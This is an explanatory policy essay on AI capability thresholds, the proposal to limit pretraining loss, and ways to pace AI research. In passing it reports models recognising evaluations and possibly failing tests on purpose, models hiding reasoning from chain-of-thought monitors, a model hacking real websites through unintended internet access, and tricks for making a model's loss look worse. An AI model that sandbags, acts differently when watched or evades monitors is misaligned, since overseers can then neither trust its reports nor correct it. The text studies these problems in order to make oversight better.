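A single score can also hide the ability that matters most. The August risk report covers Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Model 2 is 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, which Mowshowitz takes to be about a month of progress. But on a test of how well models can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic put little effort into giving Model 2 general skills. A government worried about AI that speeds up AI research would learn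 little from the 1.5-point difference.

### Why test results are disputed

Benchmarks stop being informative when models get nearly everything right. In the formula above, with *a* equal to 1, an extra unit of capability raises a score from 50 to 73 percent in the middle of the range, but only from 98 to 99 percent near the top. At that level, a few badly written questions can affect scores more than a real difference between models does. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench, a widely used set of hacking exercises, because the best models already score about 93 percent. An index can add harder benchmarks, but a threshold written into law as a score on one test would need replacing.

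Results also depend on how hard testers try to draw out what a model can do. In the simulated network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, and the gains showed no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt on the standard budget might succeed on a larger one, which a criminal group or foreign government could afford.

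Small samples add to the uncertainty. AISI first reported that Mythos Preview had completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in a later evaluation it completed 6 of 10. The increase may be due to better testing or to chance. A model with a 20% success rate, which is what GPT-5.5 achieved in ten attempts, would fail all ten about one time in nine. Ten straight failures are therefore weak evidence that a model is below the threshold.

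Fishery scientists know that fish aren't trying to affect a survey. AI evaluators can't be as sure about a model that recognizes it may be in a test, which is called *evaluation awareness*. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases. Only the remaining 4 percent can show how the model behaves when it isn't considering that possibility.

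Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem for risk thresholds than for capability thresholds. A model that completes a network attack has shown that it can do so, even if it suspected a test. Awareness undermines a capability test mainly when the model scores low, because it could have failed on purpose. In a risk test, however, a model that declines to misbehave may only have shown that it declines when someone might be watching. Anthropic's report lists the possibility that evaluation awareness is more common than the company believes among the limitations of its argument.

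Training can distort alignment tests as well. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that it is hard to tell whether companies have just taught their models to do well on alignment benchmarks. Cotra adds that there are no settled methods for measuring whether more powerful systems might try to undermine human control. A risk threshold for that harm would therefore need a measurement that nobody yet knows how to make.

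### Who measures and who is limited

Experts were worried about conflicts of interest before most of these disputes began. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the University of Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 166 of the 379 experts they invited in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement).

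Participants most supported the statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (average score 1.56), followed by the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54). They gave the lowest average score, −1.43, to the idea that AI companies alone should set thresholds, and −0.42 to the idea that government alone should. They preferred panels that include companies, governments, academics and the people affected.

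Participants agreed much less about what the limit should be. Most thought that thresholds need a justification (1.42), but they reached no consensus on how to justify a particular one. Support for numerical thresholds was only moderate (0.62), and almost a third of participants were neutral. Opinion varied most on whether to define some thresholds by training compute. The average score was exactly zero on whether crossing a risk threshold should automatically decide what happens to a model, mainly because participants considered current risk estimates unreliable.

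Participants from the private sector were less supportive of requiring a company to notify an independent public body when a model crosses a capability threshold, with an average score of 0.5 compared with 1.33 for everyone else. They were also less worried about the limitations of model evaluations (0.67 against 1.46). The survey doesn't represent experts in general, since most of the invitations went to one network run by the OECD, and it had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea. The results do suggest that people who work for the regulated parties see the measurements differently, as Iraq's oil ministry does.

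*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines the August report's claim that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions. The three outside reviewers work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

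Their reason for agreeing will weaken as models improve. The low risk depends on the models' limited ability, which is a reason to watch capability thresholds closely, and Anthropic's report covered models only up to 15 July. The report's case also relied partly on the company noticing misbehaviour. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Mowshowitz points to an evaluation in which Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its records after similar trouble at OpenAI.

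Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Their published criticism is some evidence that the arrangement left them free to disagree.

ICES estimates mackerel stocks and governments set the fleets' quotas. Offshore oil companies proposed their own production rates but needed a regulator's approval. An AI company usually chooses its own threshold, designs and runs the test, and decides whether its model has crossed the threshold. Government testers such as AISI supply some independent results, but Anterola and colleagues found no body with the power to enforce a threshold common to all companies. California's SB 53, for instance, penalises a developer for breaking its own safety framework, which gives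 it a reason to write a lenient one.

METR got much better access for a second study, including non-public data on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster. That is plausible, but the competitors and governments who would have to be persuaded to accept a common limit can't check the redacted evidence.

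## Pretraining loss as a proposed common limit

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use the *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a base model predicts text, to set a common limit on how far they develop their models. Models that predict text better have a lower loss, so companies would commit not to go below a certain value. A developer can measure the loss without deciding what counts as "significant" help with a weapon.

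### How to calculate the loss

For every token in a test text, an engineer looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, also called *log-perplexity*, is the average of minus the natural logarithm of those probabilities:

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates how the loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that after "I" a model gives "really" a probability of 0.2, then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 0.69 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, about 4.61 / 3 = 1.54. A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

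Two engineers who measure the same model's loss on the same text will get the same number if they also split the text into the same tokens. That agreement is what Porter meant by an objective number. The software that splits the text, called the *tokenizer*, varies between companies and models. GPT-3 uses about 50,000 distinct tokens and GPT-4 about 100,000, according to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*.

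Suppose another tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate". The model gives "choc" a probability of 0.1 and then "olate" a probability of almost 1, so the total is still 4.61. But the engineer now divides it by four tokens instead of three, and the loss drops to 1.15 even though the model is no better at predicting the sentence.

This matters for a common limit because Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Davidmanheim (2026) pointed out in the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit than they are. OpenAI staff replied that the adjustment isn't hard. One way is to divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. The three predicted words have 22 characters including spaces, so the loss is 0.21 per character with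 either tokenizer.

Companies would still need to measure loss on the same text, because a model that predicts code well may be worse at predicting legal contracts. OpenAI measured its models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training.

### What Pachocki proposed

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) starts from the equivalence between predicting text and compressing it. A computer needs fewer bits to store a token it could have predicted. In Pachocki's view, a model's intelligence comes from training better compressors, and most other methods are ways to harness it. If that is right, pretraining loss tracks general ability whether people or AI systems develop the next model.

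Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss doesn't loosen as training becomes more efficient, because loss is measured on the model itself, regardless of how much compute it took to train.

OpenAI published loss figures for its models going back to GPT-3.5, which had a loss of about 0.99. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss between about 0.68 and 0.70. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37 percent would have a loss of 0.99. The equivalent probability is 40 percent for a loss of 0.91 and 50 percent for 0.69.

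Pachocki wants developers to agree on how to evaluate models in that range, and test one another's safety arguments, by the time anyone first uses such a model. He also proposes common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would voluntarily commit not to cross the first limit "until our ability to understand and monitor AI behavior achieves a certain concrete milestone", and would then set another. Pachocki did not give a number for the first limit, though many readers took the 0.68 to 0.70 window as a hint.

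His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Some evidence links loss to this kind of monitoring. Twelve days earlier, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) had reported that models with a lower loss are better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down. When they do so, a monitor has less reasoning to read. The study called its measures imperfect proxies for how easily people can monitor a model, but this is still more evidence than lawmakers had when they chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOPs.

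The window itself has less support. Pachocki extrapolated it from recent progress and wrote that he doesn't know what the new capabilities will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Nobody can yet say what a model with a loss of 0.69 will be able to do that one at 0.75 can't, whereas an engineer can say roughly what happens to an oil reservoir when its pressure falls below the bubble point.

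Pachocki acknowledged four weaknesses:

- Companies' figures are hard to compare.
- A loss doesn't correspond to any test that people can act on, such as whether a model can break into a network.
- It ignores progress made after pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

The last of these affects how to read the whole scale. Some text, such as a random password in a piece of code, is unpredictable even in principle, so the loss can't reach zero. If the lowest possible loss on OpenAI's test is 0.6, a model that goes from 0.9 to 0.7 has eliminated two-thirds of its avoidable error. If the lowest possible loss is 0.3, the same drop eliminates only a third.

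### Why the loss began to fall faster

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), researchers at METR fitted two straight lines to the published loss figures. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws predict a slowdown.

The difference between the two rates matters to anyone planning a limit. If the loss was about 0.90 when the lines changed slope, reaching 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate but 15 months at the new one, which would be around the middle of 2027. OpenAI also has an internal model that is further along than anything it has released, and METR left that model out of the fit.

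Thirteen models is a small sample, and the break has several possible explanations. The most worrying is that OpenAI has found much better training methods, perhaps with help from its own models. Pachocki thinks AI could bring a burst of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, as it already has in mathematics.

A less dramatic explanation is that OpenAI went back to building bigger base models. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, because nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from work done after pretraining. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model released in early 2025, whose loss was about the same as that of GPT-5.5 more than a year later. OpenAI could evidently have reached a lower loss sooner by paying for larger models. The flat stretch before 2026 therefore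 partly reflects what it chose to build, and it makes the later fall look more sudden than the underlying research was. Raschka wanted to see the same figures plotted against training compute, which would help separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger training runs.

The measurement could also be misleading. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies AI progress, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the break. The sample is also all code, so a company that trained on more code would lower its loss on this test by more than its models improved in general.

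Another concern is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. If the new tokenizer splits the test code into 5 percent fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 would have been about 0.86 with the old one, a clear improvement on GPT-4's 0.91. An uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and exaggerate the sevenfold ratio. It would not produce a break in February 2026 unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again around then.

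These explanations don't rule each other out, and the recent fall looks too large to come from measurement alone. It also came in a year when AI systems made enormous advances in mathematics. It is unclear how much of the fall comes from better methods. A regulator would most want to know this, because a company can't enlarge its training runs indefinitely but may keep finding better methods.

### Kaplan's reply

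On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published the equivalent curve for Anthropic's models. Each company used its own data and units, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but can't tell which company has the lower loss.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool but thinks loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. His main evidence comes from OpenAI's models. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures, which pair each model's loss with its score on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

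| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, but o3 scored 22 points higher, mostly because of reinforcement learning. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show a smaller version of the same pattern, with nearly identical losses and scores of 130, 133 and 140.

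Anthropic scored a competitor's models on its own index, but Epoch AI's figures broadly support the scores, giving o1 about 143 and o3 about 147. Epoch AI also finds that the best scores have risen by 14 points a year since the first *reasoning models*, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The rate for models without such training is 6 points a year. Caputo (2025) had already warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many AI laws assumed more capable AI would come from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning.

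A defender of the limit could reply that o3 isn't the right comparison for GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had given GPT-4.5 the same reinforcement learning as o3, the result might have been stronger than either, and a limit of 0.89 would have prevented it. The limit would then restrict which base models are available for later training. How much the limit achieves depends on whether reinforcement learning eventually stops improving a given base model. Nobody outside the companies seems to know, and people inside them may not know either.

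Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can easily adjust training to make its loss look worse without making the model weaker. His third is that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, explains why. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of simulated tasks, and it has evidence that flawed tasks contributed to some of the recent incidents involving its models.

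OpenAI's own study connecting lower loss with hidden reasoning also found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their written reasoning shows. A limit meant to allow more time for monitoring could therefore encourage reinforcement learning that makes monitoring harder.

Kaplan would have companies go on sharing their loss figures and track three other things alongside them:

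- how capable a model is after all its training, using a score such as the Epoch index
- whether it can evade the systems that monitor it
- how much AI is speeding up AI research

Outside auditors would work inside the companies to check the results, since the most capable models are often unavailable to anyone else. Kaplan also links the measures to a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

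These measures are closer to what people fear than a loss figure is. For example, a test of whether a model can evade monitoring addresses Pachocki's reason for a limit more directly than Pachocki's measure does. But they are harder to define and assess, because the units of a capability index are arbitrary and a model that suspects it is being tested may hide how well it can evade a monitor. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, wants people to give AI's share of the research work and the state of monitoring at least as much attention as the usual performance figures.

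### Making a model look worse

AI companies have usually wanted their models to score well, but under a limit on loss, a company close to it would want a worse score.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives an extreme example in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). A company trains a model never to use the letter Z, so the model gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Minus the logarithm of zero is infinite, so a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite, even though the model could still be extremely capable.

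An auditor would notice that, but a subtler version could work nearly as well. Suppose a model's true loss is 0.70, and its developer trains it to give the correct token a probability of one in a million at one position in every hundred. The loss on each of those tokens is then 13.8, the negative natural logarithm of one in a million. If their loss was previously about average, the model's overall loss rises by 0.01 × (13.8 − 0.7), or 0.13, to 0.83. At the 2026 rate, that hides about ten months of progress, and the model is as good as before on the other 99 percent of tokens.

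Larsen and colleagues want auditors who can read the training code and data. The auditors could also give the model a little extra training to bring out any ability the company had suppressed, then measure the loss again. In the example above, this extra training would probably restore most of the missing probability.

Some cases would be harder to judge. A company may have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps in a text, and either could worsen the model's loss on ordinary next-token prediction. Auditors would have to decide whether the company had changed its method to improve its models or to get round the limit. Davidmanheim still thinks that a base model's loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, as long as nobody deliberately makes it worse on a known test text. That is a good reason to keep the text secret, and it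 rules out testing OpenAI on its own code.

### Progress saved up for later

A limit on what companies train doesn't stop their researchers from discovering better ways to train it. This creates an *overhang*, unused capacity for progress that builds up under the limit and that companies can use quickly when it ends.

Suppose all companies stop at a loss of 0.70 for a year, while their researchers keep finding improvements that would lower it by 0.156 over that time. When the limit ends, the next training run could go straight to about 0.54, if the loss can get that low. People would then face a year's worth of new abilities all at once. If researchers made only half as much progress, perhaps because they had weaker models to help them and couldn't test their ideas in full-sized runs, the loss would fall to about 0.62.

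The limit might also end early if a company broke it or somebody stole the unused methods. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, expected that China would steal them and that this would probably end the slowdown abruptly. He thinks restricting models' capabilities is a bad way to slow AI down, and prefers caps on available computing power. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, which would leave companies waiting for a milestone they can't reach or recognise.

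Larsen and colleagues take the overhang seriously but point out that almost every way to slow AI down creates one. If companies move their chips from research to other uses, they can move them back. If they delay releasing their models, the unreleased models pile up.

They analysed a simple version of the proposal, in which companies don't train any model with a lower loss for at least the next few months, and on balance they support it. An overhang is harmful overall only if the damage from the later burst of progress outweighs the benefit of the extra time. There might be no burst if governments or companies kept the limit in place or raised it gradually. They expect auditors to catch the worst manipulation, after which companies could amend the standard. They think leaving out reinforcement learning makes the limit incomplete, but not harmful unless companies treat it as a substitute for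 stronger measures.

Two of Pachocki's four weaknesses, the lack of a link to practical tests and the unknown lowest loss, make it hard to decide when a limit should start. They matter little to people who already think it is time to slow down, because those people want the limit to start now. That position is consistent, but it won't persuade a company or government that isn't already worried, and those are the ones that would need a reason for the number.

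Reinforcement learning is the harder problem for them. They think it plausible that companies could build a superhuman AI researcher from today's base models through reinforcement learning alone. That system could then most likely build even smarter ones without any company crossing the limit on loss.

Larsen and colleagues support the proposal on one condition, that a reasonable third party judges whether companies are complying. Pachocki's post doesn't name a third party. Larsen and colleagues would much more strongly favour a version that also restricted research into better pretraining methods, so that less progress built up while the limit was in force.

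## Limits on the speed of AI research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Limits on compute, capability or loss restrict what a company may build, but the letter was about how fast companies build the next model now that AI systems do a growing share of the research. The extreme case is full *recursive self-improvement*, in which a model builds its successor, which builds another, without anyone directing or understanding the work.

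The letter didn't specify what pacing would involve, and in November the AI policy writer Anton Leicht complained that nobody had defined it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also called the term vague. Existing definitions differ. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published a week after the letter, defines pacing as controlling when companies develop AI above a given level. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants capabilities to improve slowly enough for work on preventing risks to keep up. That would require comparing the speed of capabilities progress with the speed of safety progress, and nobody has a unit for the second.

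A *pace threshold* is a trigger or ceiling defined by how fast AI capability or AI research is advancing. The most developed proposals measure how much progress has accelerated, how long a company waits before using a new model for research, or how much of its computing power goes into making models more capable.

### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety policy it wrote for itself, already includes a threshold for the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the threshold is met when Anthropic observes or expects two years' normal progress in one year, judged against both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it has achieved without such help. It must also be plausible that AI accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that the trend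 will lead to even greater acceleration.

Capability indexes have an arbitrary zero point and arbitrary units, but neither affects whether the rate of progress has doubled. If a company's models used to gain 15 points a year and now gain 30, the rate has doubled, and this would still be true if every point were half the size. The ratio does still depend on the curve used to build the index.

Nobody has shown that speeding up AI research by a factor of 2 causes problems that a factor of 1.9 doesn't. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI had not yet sped up its progress by a factor of 2. The private version of the same report expressed less certainty, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible. The evaluators at METR,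 who read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. Even so, most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold of 2 by 15 July.

On 10 November, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, not on the performance of its existing models. A day earlier, in the system card (a technical document) for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, because the filing was about where the company's research was heading rather than about a single model.

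Expectations are worth counting because a new model's test scores show faster progress only after the research that produced the model is over. Anthropic admitted in its filings that it had once failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But outsiders can't check the company's forecast, because the filing omits the names of the future models and the size and timing of the expected acceleration.

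Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to slow down. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, using AI to look for threats from human and AI insiders, and doing more security research and alignment testing. It also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

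The best outside evidence on whether progress has doubled comes from METR, whose staff worked at Anthropic, at the company's invitation, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. During their stay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

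METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate seen from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate depends a good deal on the method.

| Basis for the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's version of the Epoch index | 1.9 times (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
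| The same index, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. The index may have understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

A single jump can also look like acceleration. Suppose models gain 15 points a year, and one unusually large model adds another 14 at once. That year's total is 29, almost double, but the next year's is 15 again. Mythos, a larger family of models than Anthropic's earlier Opus, could have caused such a jump. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could support this reading, but thinks the unreleased models that METR included rule it out. In *dprkay's Shortform*,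 on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well, in which case the rate of progress would have increased but not doubled.

The cause of faster AI progress is harder to establish than its pace. Progress has accelerated before without AI doing the research. Epoch AI found strong evidence of one such acceleration in three of four capability measures, apparently because of reasoning models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent acceleration at Anthropic. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration and less of the one in late 2025.

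METR's central guesses are that progress is 2.0 times as fast as before and that AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase. On those guesses, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI multiplies progress by 2.0 / 1.2, or about 1.7. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure. Anthropic's policy compares the current pace with both the old rate and the pace without AI, so whether the company has reached a doubling depends on which comparison it gives more weight.

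Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the threshold has been crossed. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study. Cotra also explains why doubling progress requires far more than twice the research. Progress comes from larger training runs and from better methods. Suppose better methods supply 60 percent of it. If training runs don't grow any faster, methods have to improve 2.7 times as fast to double the total, because 0.4 + 0.6 × 2.7 is about 2.

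Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 for this factor. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and chips for experiments. If these matter equally, and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, the pace rises only with the square root of labour. A pace 2 to 3 times as fast would then take 4 to 9 times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it would take about 10 times as much labour today. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

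Staff reports are weak evidence. METR (2026) criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and framing, and because earlier research had shown that people answer such questions badly. Kwa (2026), also of METR, later started instead from Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. If the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. On either calculation, a government threshold set at a doubling of researchers' output would be triggered well before one set at a doubling of progress.

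Readers can't settle much of this themselves because the redacted material includes METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measures and details of what might slow research. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report.

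The measurements are also getting harder to make. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November post by METR staff (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes tests of public models for abilities useful in AI research. Anthropic's models are getting closer to the maximum scores on the company's benchmarks, so a threshold based on acceleration could miss the acceleration it was meant to catch.

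### Waiting before a model helps build the next

On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a speed limit that doesn't require calculating a rate of progress. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. Amodei suggested "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", and would let a qualified agency lengthen the wait substantially. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier.

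How much a wait slows a company down depends on how much its new model would have helped. Suppose a new model lets researchers work *s* times as fast as the old one, and the company must wait *w* days before using it. During the wait, they do *w* days' work that they could have done in *w*/*s* days, so

days lost = *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

as long as the next model takes longer than *w* days to build. If the new model doubles the speed of research, a 14-day wait costs 7 days and a 75-day wait costs about 38. If the new model adds only 10 percent, the same waits cost about one day and seven days.

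People who disagree about the danger can still agree on this kind of limit, which makes it attractive. The AI Futures Project made this point about a version with a longer delay, which would allow only models at least nine months old to help with AI research. A sceptic who expects AI to contribute little to research should also expect the rule to slow research very little. The rule would also give the public access to new models before companies used them internally for research, and delay the point at which a model could secretly sabotage its successor's training.

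The formula doesn't set the length of the wait. The wait could naturally be based on the time needed to check a new model, but neither 14 days nor 60 to 90 days appears to come from measuring that time. METR's study took eleven weeks, which would fit within the longer wait. A separate exercise by METR and Redwood Research, which found weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, took three weeks, according to Bot Mutiny. Both took longer than 14 days, but they examined a company's research or security, and a prepared set of tests on a single model could be much faster.

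The only estimates of the effect come from a group that wants a much greater slowdown. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait starting in January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These figures are medians from wide ranges, and for the longer wait Lifland assumed that it applies to every improvement in a model, however small.

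That assumption is generous, because Amodei's rule would cover only models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so a company could improve its model in small steps and argue that none was significant. An enforcer would also have to decide which uses count as improving future models. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this, and would ideally exempt safety research and monitoring unless the exemption became a loophole.

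The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait absurdly short, and supposes that six more generations of Claude might follow once self-improvement takes off. Six such waits would total 84 days. If each generation doubled the speed of research, the formula would put the actual loss at 42 days. Lifland judges the experiment more favourably, partly because it lets a company practise a method it could later extend.

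Anthropic has also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues in the meantime and progress builds up as an overhang. Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time is needed. Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and the world would lose the benefits. If he is right, the wait need only be long enough for people to find and fix the problems in each new model. Lifland argues that making superhuman AI safe will probably take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, which would make even a 90-day wait far too short. He wants the United States to pause AI research while it negotiates an international slowdown.

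### A cap on computing power for research

A third approach limits how much computing power companies use to advance AI. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and let an independent auditor check the figures. A company would log every job on its chips, convert chip time into a common unit, and classify each job by whether it helps make models more capable. Experiments, training runs and the AI agents that assist with them would all count.

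Larsen and Dean give an illustrative disclosure in which a company uses 64 percent of its computing power for capability research, 19 percent for serving customers and 4 percent for research that doesn't improve capabilities. They would cap the share that advances capabilities, for example at 15 percent, and move the rest to customers and safety research. They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid burst of AI improving AI, by a year. They call the estimate rough and aren't very confident in any particular detail of the proposal.

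A cut from 64 to 15 percent leaves a company with less than a quarter of the chips it was using for research. By the square-root rule in Cotra's calculation, its methods would improve about half as fast if researchers' labour stayed the same. The actual slowdown might be larger, since much of that labour now comes from AI agents that run on the same chips.

But companies keep buying chips. If a company's total computing power triples every year, 15 percent of it will match the original 64 percent after about 16 months and then keep growing. A fixed percentage therefore delays the growth of research computing by a fixed time but doesn't stop it. The AI Futures Project had already pointed out a related drawback, that most of the extra time comes while AI is still fairly weak. It would be more valuable later, when the risks are greater and AI systems could do more of the safety research.

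The 15 percent share, like the shares the group had suggested earlier, is a policy choice that chip engineering does not determine. In August, the group had suggested minimum shares of 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research, which would leave only 5 percent for advancing capabilities. A company that disputed any of these shares would have to dispute a forecast of how fast AI will improve.

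Research is also hard to classify. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and companies know far more about their own research than an auditor does. Larsen and Dean admit that capability research has no crisp definition. They think this matters little as long as nobody can make large capability gains with computing power labelled for other purposes.

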